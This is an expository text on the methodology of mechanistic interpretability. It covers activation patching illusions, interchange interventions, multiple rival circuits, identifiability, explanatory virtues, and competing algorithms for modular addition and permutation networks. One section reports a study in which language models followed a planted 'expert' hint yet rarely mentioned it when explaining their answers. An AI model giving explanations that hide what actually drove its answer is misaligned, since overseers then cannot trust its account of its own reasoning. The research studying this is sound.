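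A network often spreads a piece of information over many units. In that case, researchers look for a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations, and patch only the activation along it. Makelov and colleagues show how this patching can succeed for the wrong reason, using a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input unchanged.

In a network with three hidden units, the first and third copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect on it. With an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). If we take the direction that combines the first two units equally and patch it from the second run into the first, the units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though neither of the first two units normally carries the signal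 to the output. The patch used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, while the third, which normally carries the signal, stayed at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used a program to search the MLP block of the ninth layer for a direction that made the network respond as if the two names had swapped places. They then compared this direction with one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

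| What they patched | Reduction in the lead for the correct name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| The chosen direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The chosen direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, which is suspicious because patching the whole block, including that direction, slightly *increased* the lead. The third row helps explain this. If the network normally uses the direction, removing the part of it that cannot affect the output should not matter, but here it removed most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues do regard the residual-stream direction as genuine, partly because further experiments linked it to the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

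In the preprint *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives the objection some support, because Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing its units in different coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a redescription would have to mix activations from separate components. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a program that searches for a direction with a certain effect will tend to find one, so the effect alone cannot rule out that the patch opened a pathway the network does not normally use.

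### Interchange interventions

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers replace an internal state with the state from another input and check whether the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain units in the adding network hold the carry. The sum 27 + 35 needs a carry, and 21 + 34 does not. If researchers copy the values of those units from the first run into the second, the answer to 21 + 34 should change from 55 to 65. There would be no reason to expect 65 from a network that looked up whole answers in a table, because 65 is not the answer to either sum.

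The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Copying a unit's value from one run into another can eliminate rival explanations that survive ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating B by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, which suggests that only A matters, but ablating A suggests equally well that only B does. If researchers instead give the network an input of 0 and copy in A's value from a run where it was 1, the output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters. The same experiment on B refutes the claim that only A matters.

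A high score does not rule out an incompatible algorithm that scores just as well. Researchers also have to decide which activations correspond to each step of the algorithm, and a flexible enough search for a match can succeed even when the network does not run the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations for random networks. Researchers often report the score as a single number, without a margin of error or a comparison with a random network.

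### Circuits that every task needs

If ablating a circuit ruins a task, the circuit may be doing a job that every task requires. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this rival explanation in a preprint, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five recent language models and six tasks, including addition, simple logic, science questions and the task with Mary and John.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the network's parts with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then compared the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random parts of the same number and kind. Ablating circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks did clearly more damage on every task except logic, so the circuits for those tasks passed this test of necessity.

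Performance on a task usually fell about as much when Li and Subramani ablated another task's circuit as when they ablated its own. The table gives two figures in each cell because they estimated influence in two ways.

| What the circuits consist of | Median share of each example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another's |
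|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points |
| Individual MLP units | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points |

The larger parts recur from one example to the next but are not specific to the task, and few of the single units recur, though they are much more specific. The task with Mary and John was an exception, because ablating its own circuit of single units left accuracy unchanged. Most of the main experiments set activations to zero, which can do general damage, but the conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead.

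One reason for the low specificity is that the circuits share many parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 parts in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. These may perform general work such as retrieving stored facts. Sharing them may help the network handle new tasks, but they do not explain what is distinctive about addition. Addition also had some parts of its own. Ablating the parts that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

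Li and Subramani studied other networks and selected parts automatically, without working out what each head does, so their results do not refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The results are stronger evidence against treating an automatically selected circuit as the mechanism for a task. For the same task, only 23 per cent of the heads and blocks that either method selected appeared in both circuits, whereas the circuits that one of the methods selected for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent on average.

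### Whether a model's explanation draws on the real cause

When a language model is asked to explain an answer it has just given, its explanation may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may be a plausible story built from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), another preprint, tests these rival accounts in a case where the cause is known.

Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why, one model mentioned the expert in 6.4 per cent of cases and the other two in under 2 per cent. We cannot tell from these omissions which rival explanation is right, because a model could use the hint in producing its stated reasons without mentioning it.

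Three kinds of experiment seemed to show that the explanations did use the hint, until Eftekharizadeh compared each with a suitable control:

- *Finding the important parts.* A few components seemed to account for much of the hint's effect on the explanation. But their advantage over random components of the same kind was too small to meet a standard fixed in advance.
- *Patching.* Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation changed a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a run where the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the hint named.
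- *Finding a direction.* In Llama-3.2-3B, a set of directions accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in activations between hints. Erasing the relevant direction affected the explanation more than erasing a random one did. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the hints, produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect.

The last result shows why the choice of control matters. Comparison with a random direction ruled out the possibility that erasing any direction would have as large an effect, but only the control with scrambled labels showed that most of the effect could come from the fitting procedure. Even the full effect was only about 0.28 per cent of what changing the hint itself would do.

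A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard in one experiment, where Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along the direction with its value under a different hint. But this replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, so the size of the change may explain the result. The design also confounded which option the expert named with whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, because that answer stayed the same when the hint changed.

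Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that use of the hint is "not established". The failed controls rule out the claim that these experiments showed the hint was used, but the explanations may still depend on it through a pathway the experiments did not test.

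## When several explanations of a network pass the same tests

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions rule out every other explanation. The term comes from statistics. Interpretability researchers rarely claim that their explanations are identifiable, but many write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether there is only one by training networks small enough to go through the possible explanations one by one.

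A researcher can search for an explanation in two ways. She can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, or she can propose an algorithm and then look for activations that behave like its variables, as in the test for a carry in the adding network. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

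### A network with two inputs

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

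In the search that starts with circuits, Méloux and colleagues cut the network down in every possible way and kept each version that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of the remaining units. One unit can match several gates. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "yes", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as it fits the readings of the units that feed into this one.

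The search that starts with algorithms took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning their intermediate steps to groups of units. An assignment passed if every interchange intervention produced the output the algorithm predicted.

| Search | What they counted | Number with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
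| Algorithm first | Algorithms, out of the two tested | 2 |
| Algorithm first | Ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

More data about the network's answers would not have reduced these numbers, because XOR has only four input combinations and the network gets all of them right.

Larger networks had far more explanations. With two units in each hidden layer, the circuit-first search found a median of 38 explanations per network, and the algorithm-first search found a median of 8. With five units per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. When Méloux and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and trained it on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare. They found no significant change beyond four gates.

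Some of these explanations are not real rivals. Méloux and colleagues list every way to match an algorithm to the units of another XOR network. In one algorithm that passed, one unit computes "at least one input is 1" and another computes "not both". In a second, the same two units compute "neither" and "both". These are the same distinctions with 0 and 1 swapped, so there is no fact about which of the two algorithms the network runs. Some of the 85 circuits probably also differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. Removing such duplicates would shrink the counts but still leave more than one explanation, because the list also includes cases where the same step can be assigned to either of two units.

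XOR networks are tiny, but Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with a bigger network. They trained it to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

An algorithm makes predictions about a network's activations only together with a *mapping*, which specifies the activations that correspond to each of its variables. The simplest kind of mapping gives each variable its own units. Researchers usually allow *linear* mappings as well, where a variable corresponds to weighted sums of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under these assumptions:

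- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as it is with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore include a separate rule for every combination of inputs a researcher might swap, and each rule can select activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The perfect score then comes from the mapping and is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

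Sutter and colleagues also fitted such mappings to Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, on the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm's one intermediate step records whether the last clause begins with the first name or the second. With flexible mappings, the algorithm scored 100 per cent even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. These networks do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover. With linear mappings, the score for the model with 410 million parameters rose only as the model learned the task.

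The flexible mappings failed one test, scoring poorly on sentences with names that Sutter and colleagues had not used in fitting them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample, so testing on new cases can expose some false matches.

The obvious reply is to restrict which mappings count. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Neuroscientists often fit linear mappings between brains and models, but some researchers think even these are too permissive, and others think they may be too restrictive.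 Sutter and colleagues also report that their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear mapping can supply part of the solution itself.

The mapping between the algorithm and the network is an auxiliary assumption, so it raises the Duhem–Quine problem. If a researcher may choose a new mapping after each failed prediction, no interchange intervention can refute her algorithm. Requiring her to choose the kind of mapping in advance makes the algorithm refutable, but she then needs separate evidence that the network stores information in that way.

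### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but after finding one they can look for a second. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks, and searched for small sets of connections that could do a task with all the others set to zero. Each new search penalized reusing connections found in earlier searches.

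Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both ranked the correct name first every time on the task with Mary and John. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Over twenty searches, the circuits averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmarks overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

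Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are present and active when the model runs normally, but this goes beyond their evidence. A circuit that works when more than 95 per cent of the connections are set to zero may not do the same job in the intact model. Removing only the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, or connections outside both circuits interfere with the second. In either case, the second circuit is not a complete spare mechanism that can take over when the first is removed.

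They also found a circuit of just three connections that is right 86.7 per cent of the time. In isolation, it is a simple chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. In the intact model, cutting any one of the connections left accuracy above 99 per cent, and cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. If the intact model relied on them as a chain, cutting one would do as much damage as cutting all three. The connections clearly matter, but their role in the intact model must differ from their role in isolation.

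Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why there are so many circuits. If each connection adds a small amount to the model's preference for one name, many different sets of connections will add up to nearly the same total. Even a hundred connections have about 10³⁰ subsets. The totals do not have to be equal, because the model gives the right answer as long as "Mary" scores higher than "John".

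This suggests that a stricter test should leave fewer circuits. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this using a search method called Edge Pruning. They first required circuits only to get the task right, and then required them to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent. The circuits also became larger, but that doesn't explain the rise, because random sets of that size would overlap by less than 1 per cent. Many of the alternatives had apparently passed because the first test covered little of what the model does.

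### Circuits that depend on the analyst's choices

A researcher who looks for a circuit has to decide how to ablate connections, how to score the result and how many connections to keep. In the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measures how much these choices matter. Mahale set the plan before running the main study and took every option from published software. The options gave 15,840 combinations of settings for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how many parts it involves.

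The measure of instability is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, this is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the statements. For example, suppose six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers. There are 90 ways to pick two of them in order, and the two agree in 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 of these, so F is 1 − 42/90, or about 0.53.

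In Mahale's study, F was 0.73. The most common statement was that early layers produced the behaviour, and the next most common was that late layers did. Much of the disagreement came from differences in the circuits' size. Among circuits of the same size, F was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random sets of connections. Mahale therefore explicitly declines to conclude that discovered circuits are no better than random ones, and makes no claim about larger models or other tasks.

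The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. With 20 connections, F was 0.34 for discovered circuits and 0.66 for random ones. With 500, the values were 0.43 and 0.14. Large random circuits touch nearly every part of the model, so they almost always lead to the same statement. Their F was exactly zero from 1,000 connections upward, which shows that a result can be perfectly stable without being informative.

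Many of the discovered circuits were also poor explanations. One of the four scoring methods rejected only 13 out of 3,960 circuits, while another rejected 3,083, so more than half of the circuits that remained came from the most lenient method. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Disagreement among such circuits is not surprising. But having everyone use the same scoring method reduced F only to 0.59, so the lenient method does not fully explain the disagreement.

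### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits can look different without working differently. It shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. In its copying task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, and has to predict D. Makou and colleagues built these sequences from words in four frequency groups, plus a mixed group, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

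Circuits for different groups shared somewhat fewer connections than circuits for the same group. A researcher who compared only their structure might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Makou and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- *Transfer.* They added the connections found for only one group to a core shared by all the groups. These connections improved accuracy on the other groups by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own.
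- *Repetition.* They extracted three circuits for each group, using new sequences each time. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three, but each circuit did about as well on the sequences for the other two as on its own.
- *Interchange.* When they swapped internal states between groups, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models.

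Makou and colleagues also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different parts. In these networks, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes it less likely that the main result is just a failure to notice specialization, though they did not look for it at particular positions in the text or in features inside a component.

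Another part of their evidence is weaker. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78 to 93 per cent of cases. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes would still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. Mahale corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the GPT-2 circuits was only 0.015, and Mahale concludes that these circuits are not one mechanism described in different words.

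The two studies used different models, tasks and search methods, so both conclusions may be correct. The interchange experiments are the best evidence that the copying circuits share a mechanism, because they test internal states as well as answers. Mahale's result is a reason not to assume the same of every set of circuits that perform equally well, since circuits with similar accuracy can still fail on different sentences.

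### Noise, redundancy and weak tests

There are three different reasons why researchers may end up with several explanations of one network, and they call for different remedies.

| Reason | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimation | The result changes when researchers repeat the search on another sample of inputs | More data, or combining the results of many searches |
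| Redundancy in the network | Removing one route from the intact network does little, but removing several does a lot | An explanation that includes all the routes |
| Tests too weak to decide | A stricter test rejects some of the explanations | Stricter tests, or independent evidence for restricting the candidates |

There is clear evidence of noise. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and two co-authors showed in a separate 2025 paper that the scores many methods use to select connections vary considerably between inputs. Makou and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping only connections selected in most of their repeated searches, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But noise cannot explain the XOR results, where there was nothing left to sample. It also explains little of the disagreement in Mahale's study, where using the same sample of prompts for every analysis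 lowered F by less than 0.001.

Making a method more stable does not always make its results more accurate. Given the same data and cutoff, the popular search method ACDC finds nearly the same circuit every time, partly because it always checks the attention heads in the order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied the order, the resulting circuits shared only 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in any of them. The fixed order had hidden these alternative circuits without providing any reason to reject them.

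If a network has two working routes, more data will not reduce them to one, and the explanations that describe them are not rivals. Two circuits are rivals only if each is supposed to be the sole mechanism, just as Ruth's bulb and fuse were rivals only on the assumption that a single fault had put out her lamp. To find out whether a network is redundant, researchers have to remove the routes separately and together while leaving everything else intact. Showing that each route works alone is not enough, as the chain of three connections demonstrates.

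Weak tests are the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can require a circuit to reproduce all of the model's probabilities, and they can test a mapping on new names. They can also test a circuit with only the connections that the search selected. Many instead keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 percentage points.

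But stricter tests may still leave several explanations. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with anything left out shown to have no causal effect. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would settle the matter. If two explanations predict every result equally well, any preference between them has to be based on something other than their predictions.

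### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does, and several explanations can do that. Méloux and colleagues see this view in the dispute over interpretability illusions, where Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still predict the effects of interventions.

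How far the pragmatic view is right depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a small program that picks the right name can use either of the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found, without asking which one GPT-2 relies on. An engineer who wants to stop GPT-2 from doing the task does need to know, because disabling one circuit may leave another that still works. Explanations that agree on every test so far may also diverge on later tests, as the flexible mappings did on new names. Researchers who take the pragmatic view therefore still need to test alternatives, but they can use their purpose to decide which differences are worth testing.

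Nobody needs to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. The same is true of the two XOR algorithms that differ only in swapping 0 and 1. Explanations that place the algorithm in different locations are not equivalent in this way, because they make claims about different units, but those claims can all be true. Each perfect match correctly predicts what happens when researchers swap the activations it names, and the matches conflict only if someone adds that the algorithm runs only there.

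The further claim that a match is the only one needs its own evidence. Someone who has found one match and has not looked for others may know that those units behave as the algorithm predicts, but she does not know that no other units do. If closure holds, knowing that hers is the only match would put her in a position to know that the other 158 matches do not exist. She cannot know that, because they do exist.

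She can still make a claim about what the surviving explanations have in common, as Dellsén recommends when several theories of the origin of life remain plausible. For example, most of the individual connections in the copying circuits found in the largest Pythia model differed between separate searches, but every search included the same 25 attention heads. When the model has to predict the next word, these heads attend to the word that followed the current word when it first appeared. The evidence for the role of these heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one list of connections between them.

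## Choosing between rival algorithms for the same trained network

When two accounts of a network have passed the same tests, a researcher can still ask which is the better explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to make this comparison systematic. They collect explanatory virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, define most of them mathematically and use them to grade interpretability methods. They regard the virtues as signs of truth, and so as reasons to believe one account over another.

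### Explanatory virtues for networks

An explanation first has to qualify. Besides being falsifiable, it must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it and trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. Explanations that qualify can then have more or less of each virtue. These are the main ones:

| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data it was built to fit |
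| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes data that researchers collect later |
| Precision | How narrowly it restricts what they should expect to observe |
| Co-explanation | How much better it predicts observations together than one at a time |
| Simplicity | How few things it posits, how short its description is, or how short a program could generate it |
| Being hard to vary | Whether every small change makes it worse |
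| Lawfulness | Whether it draws on general principles about networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary. They count an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Anyone who patches an explanation to fit awkward data therefore pays for the patch in added complexity.

They give a low rating to grouping similar activations into clusters, because clusters do not explain how a network gets from input to output. They rate *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, somewhat higher, but researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits give causal steps, though researchers mostly study them one at a time and seldom connect them through general laws. They consider the *compact proof*, which turns an explanation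 into a guarantee of the network's accuracy, the most promising method. Jaburi helped develop it, so this rating is not independent.

These grades are for methods, so they cannot be used to choose between two circuits that the same method found. The virtues are also of limited help in breaking ties. Accuracy and fruitfulness depend on test results, which are the same for tied rivals. If accuracy is equal, the formula for being hard to vary compares only complexity. It also covers only small edits, so two very different algorithms can both be hard to vary. The choice then depends largely on simplicity.

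But a true explanation need not be simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is accurate, precise and causal. They reject it as a good explanation because it is far too complex, though nobody doubts that it is true. A shorter rival deserves more belief for being shorter only if there is some connection between short explanations and how networks come to be.

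### Whether training produces simple networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest in their companion paper that a network must have picked up regularities in its training data if it gives right answers on new inputs, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. Researchers also often penalise large weights during training, which encourages networks to generalise.

Neither point favours a particular algorithm. A task can have a short description even if the network performs it in a roundabout way, and a penalty on large weights is not a penalty on extra steps. Tests on new inputs can also make an appeal to simplicity unnecessary. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a task in which a network learns to combine rearrangements of five objects. It trains on 40 per cent of the possible pairs, which leaves 8,640 for testing. If the network gets those right, it cannot be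 looking up memorised answers, so we can rule out a lookup table without considering its length.

Networks that learn such tasks often *grok*, meaning they memorise the training examples first and generalise only much later. Until they generalise, the long table is the true explanation and the short algorithm is false. Even after a network generalises, it may rely on many partial rules, each correct for some inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models may "resort to bags of faulty heuristics". If the rules together cover enough cases, testing the network on new inputs will not reveal that it relies on them.

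Simplicity is therefore evidence about a network only to the extent that similar training has produced simple networks before, much as Lange argues for explanations in general. Small networks that learn exact mathematical tasks, where researchers have proposed several rival algorithms, are the best place to look for a record of what training has produced.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network with attention heads to add on a clock with 113 positions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), they proposed that the network adds by rotation.

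On this account, the network turns each number into an angle. With n positions and a *frequency* k, the number a becomes the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/n, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

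For 7 + 8 on a twelve-hour clock, a frequency of 1 makes each step 30 degrees. 7 and 8 are at 210 and 240 degrees, which add up to 450, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. But 2 and 4 score almost as well, because they are only one step away. A frequency of 5 makes each step 150 degrees, which puts 2 and 4 far from 3.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
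| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer leads by 0.13. With both, it leads by 1.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations, and supported their account with ablations. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed a rival algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They varied how much the attention heads could respond to the input, and concluded that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

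The average of the points for 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and the average for 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees. Both sums equal 3 modulo 12, and both averages lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line the average is on. This is harder when the inputs are far apart on the circle, because their average is nearer the centre, where the lines are close together. The average for 7 and 8 lies 97 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle, but the average for 7 and 12 lies only 26 per cent of the way.

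Most of the evidence fit both the clock and pizza accounts, since circles, the same kinds of wave and correct answers are expected under either. To separate them, Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements. *Distance irrelevance* is close to 1 if the score for the right answer does not depend on how far apart the inputs are, as expected under the clock account. *Gradient symmetricity* is close to 1 if small changes to either input's vector affect the scores in the same way, as they should under the pizza account, in which the network just averages the vectors. Some networks looked like clocks and others like pizzas, and a single network could contain both kinds of circuit. The clock account could still be true of the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, but researchers could no longer assume it for every network that had learned the task.

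### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a more general algorithm in *A Toy Model of Universality*, with rotation as a special case. They trained networks to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The proposed algorithm assigns each permutation a matrix, or square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. This assignment is called a *representation*.

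According to this account, the network looks up matrices for the inputs a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when undoing c cancels the combined effect of a and b, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes Nanda's.

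Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in one network's scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 per cent on test data. They also found the matrices in the activations, and ablating the parts the algorithm needs destroyed performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that inputs in the same *coset* contribute nearly the same amount to a given unit. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a feature, such as putting object 5 in first place.

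In the example, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of five cosets it belongs to. The contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts object 5 in first place. The unit passes on only positive totals, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect negative ones. There are 25 combinations of object and place, enough to identify any permutation. The proposed circuit works by elimination, since each unit that fires rules out one of these combinations.

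Both accounts concerned the same kind of network and predicted the right answers. They differed over whether the units multiply matrices or sort permutations into sets. Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions, but concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed. For example, if the four corners of a tetrahedron stand for four objects, every permutation of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. The matrices for these movements form a representation. If a unit measures how far along a fixed direction one corner ends up, it gives the same value for all permutations that send the corner to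 the same place. Those permutations form a coset.

Wu and colleagues found sets of vectors like these corners in the networks' weights. They also proved that a unit's response to one input has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions. Both earlier groups had therefore described the individual units correctly, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the units multiply matrices, and the explanation by Stander and colleagues allowed many choices of numbers that would give the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues' account kept the earlier observations and replaced the incomplete explanations.

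It also provides some of the evidence needed to justify preferring simpler algorithms. Two of the representations for five objects use matrices of the same size, yet networks learn one much more often. Wu and colleagues show that a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common one and 100 for the other. Across the representations, how often networks learn each one depends on the size of its smallest set of vectors, not the size of its matrices. Training seems to favour solutions that need fewer units here, but a researcher who measured simplicity by matrix size would have missed this.

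### Judging an explanation by what it proves

Wu and colleagues did not rely on their account's being more satisfying. They used compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried out on networks that find the largest of several numbers. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. If an explanation captures how the network works, it should be possible to guarantee the accuracy with less computation. For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

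1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved if the lead is greater than that difference.

The idealised network treats every pair of permutations alike, so the second step needs only one run. Running the real network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof took 0.75 seconds.

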